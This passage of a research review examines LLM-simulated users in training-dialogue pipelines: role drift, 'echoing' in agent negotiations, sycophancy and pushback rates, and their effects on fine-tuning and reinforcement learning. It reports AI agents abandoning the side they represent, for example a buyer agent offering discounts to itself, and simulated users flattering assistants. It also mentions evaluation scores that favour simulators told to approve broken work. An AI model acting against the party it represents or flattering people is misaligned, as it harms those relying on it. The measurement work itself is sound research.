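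$$\mathbf{v}_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\bigl(h_\ell(d,\text{user}) - h_\ell(d,\text{assistant})\bigr)$$

Here $D$ is the set of dialogues and $h_\ell(d,\cdot)$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ in the given role. Both reflections are about the same dialogue, so its topic largely cancels and $\mathbf{v}_\ell$ should represent the difference between the roles.

Adding this vector to the activations while the model wrote a request made the request more like a user's, even though the prompt did not mention playing a user. At the eleventh layer, adding it raised a judge model's average score for brevity, informality and gradual release of information from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5. Subtracting it lowered the score to 1.05. For a goal about assembling furniture, adding the vector produced a short request for help, while subtracting it produced long instructions for laying out parts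 and checking them against a diagram.

Jeong and colleagues also found that the user direction pointed away from most of the 20 assistant-like traits they tested, most strongly from being accommodating, rational and cooperative. The opposition was modest. This finding fits the idea that assistant training causes the problem, but a direction found in a finished model cannot show which stage of training produced it.

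Pushing the simulator harder could make it exaggerate how real users behave. When the model played a struggling maths student at the strongest setting, it expressed doubt in 57.2% of its messages, compared with 33.7% for real students, and made mistakes in 24.7%, compared with 9.7%.

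## Simulated users slip into speaking as the assistant

In the linen-shirt dialogue, the simulated customer's second message stated the shop's returns policy and offered to walk the agent through the steps. This slide from speaking as the user to speaking as an assistant is called role drift. Ding and colleagues had to guard against it when they built UltraChat in 2023, and developers of training data still do. *ISE* (2026), a method for generating dialogues where an assistant operates a computer, instructs its simulated users to keep to the user's perspective to prevent it.

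### Forms of role drift

Sometimes a simulated user makes the request its intent describes, but in an assistant's tidy, complete prose. More seriously, it may answer its own question after the assistant says it isn't sure, which leaves the assistant nothing to do. It can also start offering help, as the shirt customer did, so that both speakers act as assistants. And it may never end the conversation, as a person could at any time, because developers train assistants to reply to every message.

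These faults can occur separately. A fault specific to human-trained simulators is that they sometimes write the assistant's reply inside the user's message and continue the conversation alone. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) checked for this and for two kinds of repetition, which were copying the intent and repeating an earlier message. UserLM-8b failed at least one of the three checks in 52.4% of conversations. Real conversations failed at least one check in 12.1% of cases, either because people repeat themselves or because the judge model made mistakes.

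### Answering one's own question

Naous and colleagues tested role drift using 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Each conversation opens with the user asking one of the questions, such as the nickname of the monster that Beauty loved, and giving four options. GPT-4o then writes an assistant's reply that admits uncertainty and asks the user for the answer. The simulator writes the user's next message and fails if it names one or two of the options. Messages that name all the options don't count as failures, because they usually just repeat the question.

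The table gives the results along with those of two other tests, described below. The first four simulators are prompted and the next three are human-trained. USP-8b is an earlier simulator trained on conversations from LMSYS, and UserLM-1b is a smaller version of UserLM-8b.

| Simulated user | Kept the user's role | Detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | Ending score (F1, out of 100) |
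|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 77.6% | 0.1% | 3.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 63.3% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.2% | under 0.1% | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.9% | 3.3% | 1.4 |
| USP-8b | 98.1% | 77.7% | 21.3 |
| UserLM-1b | 91.3% | 79.0% | 56.8 |
| UserLM-8b | 94.0% | 80.2% | 63.5 |
| People | not tested | 90.2% | not applicable |

The prompted simulators answered their own question in about 20% to 61% of cases, and those trained on human messages did so in 2% to 9%. These rates don't show how often drift occurs in ordinary dialogues, where an assistant seldom asks the user to answer the user's own question. The scoring is also slightly harsh, since a curious person might reply "is it beast?" and fail. No people took the test, so the rate of such replies is unknown, but the simulators trained on human messages rarely named an option.

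### Machine-like wording

For the detector test, Naous and colleagues ran Pangram on 2,000 opening messages from each simulator. They used only messages of 50 to 200 tokens because the detector needs enough text, so the test leaves out the very short messages that people often write. It also measures only style, so a simulated user can score badly while staying in its role, or score well while answering its own question.

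When newer assistants play the user, their messages are still rated human-written far less often than real users' messages. Gul and colleagues ran a later version of Pangram on user messages from whole conversations, joining the messages until they passed 100 words. It rated 85.1% of the text from real users as human-written. For six prompted models, the figure ranged from 0.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 8.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol.

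UserLM-8b scored 40.2% in this comparison, about half the 80% it scored in the original test. The model was the same, but the new test used a different detector and different conversations, and it covered later messages as well as openings. One possible reason for the drop is that UserLM-8b's openings are more convincing than its follow-ups. The original score is therefore not a reliable guide to how the simulator will do in other tests.

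### Ending the conversation

The ending test compares the points where a simulator stops with the real endings of PRISM conversations. The F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of the simulator's endings that were right, with recall $R$, the share of real endings that it found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

GPT-4o-mini rarely ended a conversation. If it were right nine times out of ten when it did, its score of 15.3 would mean that it had found only about 8% of the real endings. Training on human messages doesn't automatically fix this. USP-8b, which was trained that way, kept its role better than any other simulator in the table but scored only 21.3 on endings.

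Some recent prompted models do end their conversations. Gul and colleagues allowed each simulated user up to six messages. Qwen3.5-9B ended 91.1% of its conversations within that limit, GPT-5.6-Sol 49.8% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 21.8%. UserLM-8b ended only 37.5%. These figures count all endings, including badly timed ones.

Models are still poor at predicting when a user will leave a conversation. Jeong and colleagues took 735 WildChat conversations that lasted eight exchanges and had models predict, after each assistant reply, whether the user would leave. Gemini 3 Flash identified the actual last exchange in 10.7% of conversations and GPT 5.4 in 3.9%, both worse than picking one of the eight at random, which would be right 12.5% of the time. Adding the user direction to Qwen 3.5 9B's activations, at the strongest setting, raised the share of conversations it left from 48.4% to 66.8%, but it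 chose the right exchange no more often.

A simulator can also stop too soon. *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2023) describes a prompted simulator that often ended the conversation after the system had met only one or two of the simulator's requests. Simply encouraging the simulated user to stop may therefore cause it to end conversations before all its requests are met.

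### Stronger assistants are not better simulators

In the role test, GPT-4o did much worse than GPT-4o-mini, and the larger Llama did worse than the smaller one. A developer might expect the more capable model to play the user better, since it follows instructions better.

Naous and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model finds real users' messages more predictable. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

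$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. On PRISM, with the intent supplied, the small Llama assistant had a perplexity of 20.8, the large one 36.3, and UserLM-8b 7.4.

The results in *Flipping the Dialogue* are mixed on its abstract's stronger claim that better assistants yield worse simulators. The six tests also covered variety of wording, copying from the intent and sticking to the original request. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o-mini on three and lost on three. The larger Llama also beat the smaller one on three, two of them by less than a tenth of a point. With only two pairs of models, it is safer to conclude that assistant ability doesn't predict simulator quality. Size did help when models were trained to play the user, with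 UserLM-8b beating UserLM-1b on all six tests.

Gul and colleagues counted a simulated conversation as valid if it ended, conveyed at least 80% of the intent, passed checks for repetition and role-switching, and was classified as human by at least one of three detectors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced valid conversations 0.3% of the time, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B (0.4%), a far smaller and older model. GPT-5.6-Sol was the best prompted model at 6.7%, about half of UserLM-8b's 13.0%.

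### Echoing between agents

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) studied role drift in longer conversations between two models. They use "echoing" for cases where one agent abandons its role and takes on its partner's. One model played the buyer and another the seller in hotel bookings, car sales and supply-chain purchases. Each had private goals and tools, and they shared only their messages. The researchers combined 22 customer configurations with three sellers and collected more than 2,500 conversations.

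Echoing rates ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the kind of transaction. Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but 17% of supply-chain purchases. Models playing customers echoed more often than those playing sellers. In one conversation, a model trying to buy battery cells wrote a sales proposal offering them at $3.20 each. In another, a model playing a car buyer offered to include a backup camera and lower the total price. The seller agreed and started the paperwork.

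The researchers analysed only conversations that ended in a completed transaction. A developer who filters training dialogues by task success would therefore keep every case of echoing counted in these figures.

Echoing became more likely as conversations went on, and began at turn 7.6 on average. Extra reasoning before each message lowered the rate only slightly, from 37.7% to about 33%, whether the effort was low, medium or high. Telling the customer agent that it represented only the customer's interests helped some models, but Gemini-2.5-Flash's rate stayed above 60%. Another attempted fix added a reminder of the agent's role to its own earlier messages. In one case, the customer agent copied the reminder into its next message, right after offering the hotel further help.

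The most effective remedy was to make each agent fill in two fields, one for its role and one for its message. The software passed on only the message. Echoing fell to an average of 9%, but that figure covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models. For technical reasons, the researchers left out the Gemini models, including the one with the highest echoing rate (70%), so the 9% isn't comparable with that rate.

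The exact rates also depend on the judge. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's verdict in 91.1% of 150 conversations. But when both judges were run on a common sample, GPT-4o flagged echoing in 28.0% of conversations and GPT-4.1 flagged it in 46.2%.

### How far the echoing results apply to simulated users

A simulated customer in a training pipeline is in much the same position as these buyers, with no person present to object when the roles get mixed up. Training data is therefore likely to contain the same mistakes, though perhaps at different rates.

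Shekkizhar and colleagues gave both agents a score to maximise and let them negotiate, while most simulated users only have to state their needs and react. The study's basic prompt also told the model it was "a customer agent" booking a room on behalf of a human, which is close to an assistant's job. This wording can't explain all the echoing, because the echoing persisted when a stricter prompt had the agent book a room for itself.

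General-chat and service dialogues also differ in length. Suh and colleagues stop their general-chat simulations after five exchanges, before the point where echoing typically began. Service dialogues with ten or more exchanges are more exposed to echoing. There is little direct evidence on simulated users. Shekkizhar and colleagues report that the developers of CRMArena-Pro, a test for business agents, found persona errors in 5% of a sample of 20 dialogues, or one dialogue.

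### Why simulators drift

The most likely cause is that post-training teaches models to play the assistant, which also helps explain why simulated users are wordy and polite. In the role test, prompted simulators slipped into the assistant's role in only their second message, so this can happen early in a conversation.

Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that post-training data mostly puts the model in the position of a business serving a customer. This would explain why models playing customers drifted more than those playing sellers, and why most models drifted least in supply-chain purchases, where both sides are businesses. This remains a hypothesis because the researchers didn't vary the post-training. Differences in post-training might also explain why two Llama models echoed in only about 10% of conversations, less often than many larger models.

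Training a model on human messages can apparently stop it from answering its own questions while leaving other assistant habits in place. Naous and colleagues built one version of UserLM-8b on an assistant model and another on a base model. The assistant-based version stayed in the user role slightly more often (95.5% against 94.0%), but it was worse at ending conversations, with an F1 score of 57.0 against 63.5.

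A second cause is the growing context. The simulator receives its instructions only at the start, and every exchange adds more text written by an assistant. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed explanation is that models give the opening instructions less weight as the context grows.

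Jeong and colleagues found a matching change inside Qwen 3.5 9B. They had it play the user in 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages and measured how strongly its activations pointed in the user direction. This signal weakened as the conversations went on, under all four prompts they tried. Describing the user's demographics raised the signal's average strength but made the decline steeper. In a separate set of conversations, the signal's strength correlated with similarity to real users at 0.43, or 0.31 after controlling for message length, so it is far from a complete measure of realism.

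Drift may also reinforce itself, because each message the simulator writes becomes part of the context for the next. The 2023 study of task-oriented dialogue found that once a dialogue contained repeated lines, the simulator produced more of them. Something similar may happen with roles. When Shekkizhar and colleagues examined reasoning text, they found that models often inferred their role from the conversation instead of their instructions. Once a simulated customer has asked whether it can help with anything else, the conversation contains evidence that the simulator is the assistant.

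## Simulated users agree too quickly and rarely push back

In the linen-shirt dialogue, the simulated customer wanted a card refund but accepted store credit as soon as the assistant offered it. Simulated users may drop their goal for something the assistant suggests, agree with whatever it claims, or let it contradict them without objecting. Researchers have measured these faults separately, and a simulator with one may not have the others. Some newer simulators object more often than people do, although not always to the same things.

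### Dropping the goal

Naous and colleagues tested whether simulated users stick to their goal, using 2,000 questions from NaturalQuestions, a public collection of search queries. In one conversation, the user asks who sang "I'm a Nut". GPT-4o, playing the assistant, says it isn't sure and offers to explore unusual musical instruments instead. The simulator writes the user's next message, and GPT-4o judges whether the user turns down the offer and sticks to the original question.

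When playing the user, GPT-4o kept to its question in 71% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 89%. The simulators trained on human messages did so in 94% to 98% of cases, with UserLM-8b at 95%. Naous and colleagues suspect that prompted simulators accept diversions because assistant training rewards pleasing the other party. They argue that a user leads the conversation and needs to be somewhat stubborn about the goal, whereas a good assistant adapts when the conversation moves on.

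No people took this test, so the human rate is unknown, though few people who want a singer's name would accept a discussion of unusual instruments instead. Keeping to a goal seems to be a different skill from staying in the user's role. The larger Llama assistant kept to its question more often than the smaller one (78% against 55%), but it was worse at staying in role.

A sales agent tries to move customers towards a purchase they may not want. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) used 2,790 real conversations between a language-model sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these, 793 ended in a verified payment. Chen stopped each conversation at up to three points and gave the simulator the customer's profile and the real messages so far. The simulator wrote the customer's next message, and a language model then rated both that message and the customer's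 real one on a scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4).

Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. The customer was weighing up a purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. Real customers said "not now" and stopped replying, while simulated ones asked about the price. On average, the simulator placed these customers 0.40 points too close to buying. For customers who eventually paid, the error was 0.09 points.

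Some of this difference would appear even with a good simulator, because the simulator was not told who would eventually pay. If two customers have had the same conversation so far and one is about to lose interest, the simulator has no basis for treating them differently, so it will make one too keen and the other too reluctant. These errors should cancel out across all customers, but Chen's simulator was too keen overall, so it also had a bias towards buying.

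Chen then changed the prompt to say that the simulator could be uninterested, curt or impatient. This reduced the overall bias to about a fifth, but the gap between the two groups hardly changed, because the simulator now made eventual buyers too reluctant. Chen concludes that prompting cannot fix the problem. Another reading is that the prompt fixed most of the bias and much of the remaining gap comes from information the simulator never had.

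### Agreeing with the assistant

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of how much people and simulated users agree with an assistant. The researchers invited back contributors to the PRISM collection from two years earlier, and 530 of them, from 52 countries, took part. Each person talked to four versions of a Llama assistant without knowing which was which. One was the standard model, one had a description of the person in its prompt, and two had further training on PRISM participants' preferences. The conversations covered a topic of the person's choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing.

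The researchers then had GPT-4o simulate each participant, using the person's demographic details, their description of how an AI should behave and their account of their own values. Each simulated participant got the same instructions about topics and talked to the same four assistants. The experiment produced about 8,500 conversations with human participants and about 8,500 with simulated ones.

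GPT-5.4 scored the users' sycophancy from 1 to 10, counting excessive praise, unwarranted agreement and requests for validation. People averaged 1.18, and 90% of their scores were the minimum of 1. Simulated users averaged 3.41. The assistant was more sycophantic than the people it talked to, but less sycophantic than the simulated users. The simulated users' scores rose sharply in their first reply to the assistant and kept rising, while people's rose only slightly.

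Kirk and colleagues also examined how each side's sycophancy predicted the other's next message, in conversations with at least three user messages. In simplified form, their model for the assistant is

$$m_t = a + b\,u_{t-1} + c\,m_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $m_t$ is the assistant's sycophancy score at turn $t$, $u_{t-1}$ is the user's score at the previous turn, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error term. The full version also allows for differences between participants and between conversations. Including the assistant's previous score $m_{t-1}$ separates the user's apparent influence from the assistant's tendency to continue as before.

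With people, the influence of the user's sycophancy on the assistant's, $b$, was 0.151, so a user who was one point more sycophantic tended to get a slightly more sycophantic reply. With simulated users, $b$ was −0.084, meaning that the assistant became slightly less sycophantic after a more sycophantic message. The assistant's influence on the user was 0.057 in both cases. Sycophancy therefore built up between people and assistants, but in simulated conversations only the assistant's sycophancy encouraged more from the user.

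Although $b$ is negative, the assistants' average sycophancy score was 0.41 points higher with simulated users than with people. Kirk and colleagues attribute some of the change in the assistants to the simulated users' different topics and style. Simulated users tended to choose familiar policy debates such as remote work, while only people raised some sensitive subjects, including abortion.

The gap in average user sycophancy is convincingly large, but the values of $b$ are less certain. They describe which scores tend to follow which, without showing that one causes the other. The value for humans also depends on the few messages in which people were sycophantic. The sycophancy score combines praise with agreement, so we can't tell from it how often a simulated user accepted a false claim. Kirk and colleagues describe their simulator as a common but fairly naive design, and a newer model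 might behave differently.

Developers can also miss over-acceptance when they assess a simulator. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* that combined scores from three earlier evaluation methods were better for simulated users who had been told to approve broken work.

### Changing one's mind without a reason

People do change their minds during conversations with chatbots, so a realistic simulated user should sometimes concede. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people consider controversial topics, either by debating a chatbot or by reading a fixed statement. On a five-point scale, those who debated the standard chatbot changed their opinions by 0.122 points more than those who read the statement, a difference that chance could explain. The chatbot's position moved by 1.2 points more than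 the fixed statement's. People's responses varied, though, and 73 of the 166 who debated a chatbot reported some change of opinion.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They asked people how much they agreed with a claim after each message from a GPT-5 persuader. In one analysis, 44 people barely changed how much they agreed, while 40 changed a lot, mostly early on, and then moved part of the way back.

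Moore and colleagues then tested simulated users with a persuader that gave no arguments and only repeated that the claim was true or false. On a scale from 0 to 1, this repetition moved a plain prompted simulator an average of 0.076 further than GPT-5's arguments did. In the example they highlight, the simulated user began at 0.03, almost complete disagreement, on the claim that governments should have the right to censor the internet. GPT-5's arguments left it at 0.03, but repetition moved it to 0.92.

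In an invented example of such a concession, the intent describes a user who opposes internet censorship because a government could use it to hide its own failures. The assistant replies that governments should have the right to censor the internet, but gives no reason. A person with this view might write "ok but who stops them hiding their own mistakes", which keeps the position and gives the assistant something to answer. A simulated user might instead write, "That's a fair point. I can see now why governments need this power," although the assistant hasn't addressed the user's worry. A realistic concession would need an argument to respond to, such as a proposal for courts to review each decision.

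The censorship case is extreme, since the average is much smaller. Moore and colleagues also didn't test the repetitive persuader on people, so the claim that people would resist it is based on common sense.

Some simulators have the opposite fault and hold their position too firmly. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, had eight models play people who had posted an opinion on ChangeMyView, an online forum where posters publicly mark the replies that change their mind. The models judged 3,016 pairs of replies, each containing one that had persuaded the real poster and one that had not. All eight models agreed with the real posters only slightly more often than chance. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about three-quarters of the unsuccessful replies, while GLM-4.7 rejected about three-fifths of the successful ones. The models only answered yes or no to a single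 reply, so they might behave differently in a conversation.

### Objecting to the assistant

In service tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers kept cooperating when the agent made errors and used less accusatory language than people did. However, *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) shows that simulated users do sometimes push back.

Huang searched WildChat for conversations where the user stated an opinion and the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed it. Simulators received each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message, or declined to reply. GPT-6.1-Sol labelled the real and simulated messages without being told which were which. It counted a message as pushback if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on their own position.

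The main comparison used 855 challenges, where the assistant disagreed with the user, and 922 endorsements, where it agreed. People who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6-Luna, the main simulator, pushed back after 27.1% of each, so it objected more often than people did but did not object more to challenges than to endorsements.

Huang summarises this with a measure called the stance gap:

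$$D = \bigl[P_{\text{sim}}(\text{pushback} \mid \text{challenge}) - P_{\text{sim}}(\text{pushback} \mid \text{endorsement})\bigr] - \bigl[P_{\text{real}}(\text{pushback} \mid \text{challenge}) - P_{\text{real}}(\text{pushback} \mid \text{endorsement})\bigr]$$

$D$ is zero if being challenged raises the simulator's pushback rate as much as it raises people's, and negative if it raises the simulator's rate less. If a simulator is equally argumentative after every reply, this adds the same amount to its pushback rates with and without a challenge, so the excess cancels out of $D$. For Luna, $D$ was −0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to −0.08).

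Part of the gap depends on what counts as pushback. After 21.2% of challenges, Luna generated a message saying that the assistant had misread the request, often starting with "I meant". People wrote such messages after 5.7% of challenges. Huang's labels treat these messages as corrections of a misunderstanding, but a language model that reviewed 40 of them classified 19 as repeating the original demand in other words. If 30% to 50% of these messages count as pushback, $D$ shrinks to between −0.08 and −0.05, and if all of them do, it disappears.

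### Correctness and disagreement

How often Luna pushed back depended heavily on whether the assistant was right. Huang had a language model judge whether the assistant's position in each conversation was right. That position was either an objection the assistant raised to the user or an opinion of the user's that it endorsed. The table gives the share of replies that contained pushback.

| What the assistant did | People | GPT-6-Luna |
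|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user, judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed the user's opinion, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed the user's opinion, judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

The last row is the strangest, because Luna objects more than half the time even though the assistant has just agreed with the user. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, because crossing the edge takes forever while the black hole evaporates in a finite time. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the crossing. The real user then restated the argument. Luna was supposed to hold the same opinion, but it replied that the argument failed because the infinite time came from the choice of coordinates.

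Huang compares this to the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty informed people have imagining what it is like not to know something. An assistant model has learned a lot of physics, and its training encourages it to correct mistakes. Assistant training might therefore make a simulated user both give way on the user's preferences and argue about facts. The user direction that Jeong and colleagues found, which opposes both accommodating and rational traits, fits this idea, but they studied a different model and did not test fact-checking.

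The evidence is stronger for endorsements than for challenges. When Claude Opus 5.5 instead judged whether 144 challenges were correct, pushback roughly doubled when the assistant was wrong, both for people (from 13.8% to 26.6%) and for Luna (from 25.4% to 49.5%). Luna still objected more often, but its relative increase was about the same as people's. Huang reports no such recheck for endorsements. However, in 20 conversations where Luna disputed an endorsement, a model reviewer found that Luna had corrected the user's own claim in ten, and no real user had.

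### Newer simulators differ

Huang also tested four other simulators, three of them on only about 200 conversations each. The human figures in the table vary slightly because each row uses a different set of conversations.

| Simulated user | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference (points) | People's difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 | 12.3 |
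| GPT-6.1-Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 | 11.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 | 11.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 | 11.8 |

Sol, Sonnet and Opus responded to challenges much more like people do, but they objected far too often overall. All three also pushed back more when the assistant was wrong. Haiku objected a little less than people, and there were too few conversations to tell whether its response to challenges matched people's or Luna's. A developer therefore has to measure both how often a simulator objects and what makes it object, because one does not predict the other.

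Huang selected unusually clear challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, people pushed back only 8% to 10% of the time, so the 20.5% figure would be too high a target for ordinary disagreements. The challenges and endorsements also came from different kinds of conversation. In the largest batch that Huang selected by a single method, Luna's $D$ was smaller, at −0.08. The judge is a further weakness because it comes from the same model family as Luna. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, $D$ was also negative on 100 conversations, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 it was near zero.

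People can also react to a challenge by leaving. In a random sample of 300 conversations, the gap widened to −0.17 when Huang counted silence as no pushback. People were slightly more likely to leave after a challenge, while Luna was more likely to leave after an endorsement.

### Two attempted fixes

Huang first tried showing Luna three real users' reactions to similar challenges or endorsements. This brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's, at about 24%, but it still objected equally often to challenges and endorsements. Three randomly chosen reactions worked about as well, so Luna seems to have learned from the examples how often to object, but not when.

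The other fix was to instruct Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed. On 360 conversations, this restored a realistic difference between challenges and endorsements. Most of the improvement came from Luna disputing 41.3% of endorsements of mistaken opinions, down from 56.6%. When the assistant wrongly challenged the user, Luna's pushback hardly changed, from 53.7% to 52.0%. Because the prompt named the behaviour Huang was measuring, Luna may have followed the instruction without reasoning any more like the user. That may be good enough for training dialogues, and a developer can go further by writing specific objections into the intent.

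## How an unrealistic user changes what the assistant learns

The effect of an unrealistic simulated user depends on the training method.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Even when developers mask the user's messages, those messages determine how often each context occurs in training. Over a large set of simulated dialogues, the average loss per reply is

$$L_{\text{sim}}(\theta) = \sum_{c} P_{\text{sim}}(c)\,\ell_\theta(c)$$

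Here $c$ is a context, including the user's latest message, $P_{\text{sim}}(c)$ is how often $c$ occurs in the simulated dialogues, and $\ell_\theta(c)$ is the assistant's average loss on the replies it should give there. With real users, the assistant's performance depends on the same sum with $P_{\text{real}}(c)$ in place of $P_{\text{sim}}(c)$. If the simulator never produces a context, $P_{\text{sim}}(c)$ is zero, so the assistant's loss there does not affect the total.

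Rare contexts have almost as little influence. As a made-up example, suppose that real users object in 10% of their replies to the assistant and simulated users in 1%, and that each reply is independent of the others. The chance of at least one objection in four replies is

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\% \text{ (real)}, \qquad 1 - 0.99^4 \approx 4\% \text{ (simulated)}$$

A set of 10,000 simulated dialogues would then include about 400 with an objection, compared with about 3,400 if the users were real. Suppose also that the assistant's loss is 1 after a cooperative message and 5 after an objection. Learning to handle objections as well as it handles cooperative messages would reduce its average loss with real users from 1.4 to 1. In training, the same improvement would reduce the loss only from 1.04 to 1, so the incentive to learn it is a tenth as large.

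Real objections probably cluster, because a dissatisfied customer may object three times in a row, so fewer than 34% of real conversations would contain one. Huang found that some newer simulators object more often than people do, which shifts the training data in the opposite direction. At a hypothetical rate of 30% per reply, 76% of four-reply conversations would contain an objection, and the assistant would get too much practice with disputes.

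An assistant may still reply sensibly in a situation missing from its training dialogues, such as a user objecting, because the same parameters produce every reply and the base model was trained on many arguments between people. Bad habits may also carry over, so an assistant that always carried on with the task after each user message in training may do the same after "no, that's not what I asked for".

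Simulated dialogues can also leave out the mistakes the assistant itself would make, because a stronger model often wrote the replies. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maths tutor that makes a small error early in a lesson. The student gets confused or points out the error, but the tutor has trained only on flawless lessons and hasn't learned to recover. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) describes the same problem in methods that train a model on conversation histories from an earlier version of itself.

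This problem can grow during a task. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) measured how far a model's histories differed from those of the expert it was trained to imitate. The difference dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then continued to rise. These were software tasks without a simulated customer, so the model's own actions caused the difference. A simulated user who overlooks mistakes would add to the problem, because the training data would contain few examples of anyone pointing them out.

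### Keeping only successful dialogues

Many developers discard dialogues in which the assistant failed. If objections make failure more likely, this makes them even rarer in the training data. The share of successful dialogues that contain an objection is

$$P(\text{objection} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{P(\text{objection})\,P(\text{success} \mid \text{objection})}{P(\text{success})}$$

To continue the made-up example, suppose the assistant succeeds in 80% of conversations without an objection and 40% of those with one. Keeping only the successes would reduce the share with an objection from 4% to 2% in the simulated data and from 34% to about 20% in real conversations.

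A filter that keeps only successful dialogues removes those where the user gives up, and those where the assistant handled an objection well but later failed for another reason. It keeps dialogues where the simulated customer helped by conceding too early or supplying a fact that only the assistant should know. Meituan leaves failed tool calls in the transcript but excludes them from the loss. This preserves some examples of recovery, but it can't restore the dialogues that the filter has already removed.

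### Training on the user's messages as well

A developer can include the user's messages in the loss, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$L_\lambda(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\log p_\theta(v_t \mid C_{t-1}, u_t) + \lambda \log p_\theta(u_t \mid C_{t-1})\bigr]$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 masks the user's tokens, and setting it to 1 counts every token equally. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a paper on persona-based dialogue, compares training on every token with training on only the final reply, which is stricter than masking the user. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses different masks for two versions of a model. One version trains on every assistant turn, and the other, which reasons before answering, trains on one assistant turn at a time.

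When $\lambda$ is above zero, the assistant learns both to answer the simulated user's messages and to predict them. It therefore trains on a simulated customer's excessive thanks, early agreement and invented shop policies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends masking prompts because training on them wastes part of the training signal and may lead the model to memorise them. Memorisation seems a greater risk with simulated users because their messages are less varied than people's.

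Even so, some experiments favour including the prompt in the training loss. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, found that doing so helped most when instructions were long and answers short, or when there were few training examples. They attribute the benefit to less overfitting. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) tested five models and three datasets, and got the best results with a low-to-moderate weight on the prompt.

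These results are about instruction data in general, so they don't show that training on simulated follow-ups is useful. Chat data often has short user messages and long answers, the reverse of the case where Shi and colleagues found the largest benefit. A developer who wants to try a small $\lambda$ could apply it to real opening messages and keep the simulated ones masked.

### Preference learning

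Preference learning has the same gap in coverage, because it compares replies only in contexts that the simulator produced. If the simulated user also continues the conversation from each candidate reply, its reactions can make the comparison less informative. Suppose a customer wants a card refund, and one reply offers it while the other offers store credit. If the simulated user happily accepts either, its reaction gives a judge no reason to score them differently. The recorded preference is then random or depends on something irrelevant, such as length. A judge who can read the customer's intent should still prefer the refund.

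### Reinforcement learning: the user as the environment

In reinforcement learning, an environment's transition function gives the probability of each possible next situation after an action. Suh and colleagues point out that in a conversation, the user has this function. The probability of a whole conversation $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_{\text{sim}}(u_t \mid C_{t-1}, \Psi)\; p_\theta(v_t \mid C_{t-1}, u_t)$$

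Training changes only the assistant's behaviour, to raise its average score over conversations with the simulated user. The simulated user's behaviour determines what happens after each reply, and so which replies lead to high scores. Suh and colleagues describe prompted simulators as nearly deterministic, while people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. An assistant that practises with such a simulator may become good at only a narrow range of conversations.

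Wang and colleagues calculated how far an assistant's results with a simulator can differ from its results with people. For a conversation of $H$ exchanges with a reward of at most $R_{\max}$ for each, they show that

$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H - i)\,\delta_i$$

$J$ is the expected total reward, and $\delta_i$ measures how much the simulator's reaction at exchange $i$ differs from a real user's by summing the absolute differences in probability over all possible reactions. Earlier differences get a larger weight because they affect the rest of the conversation.

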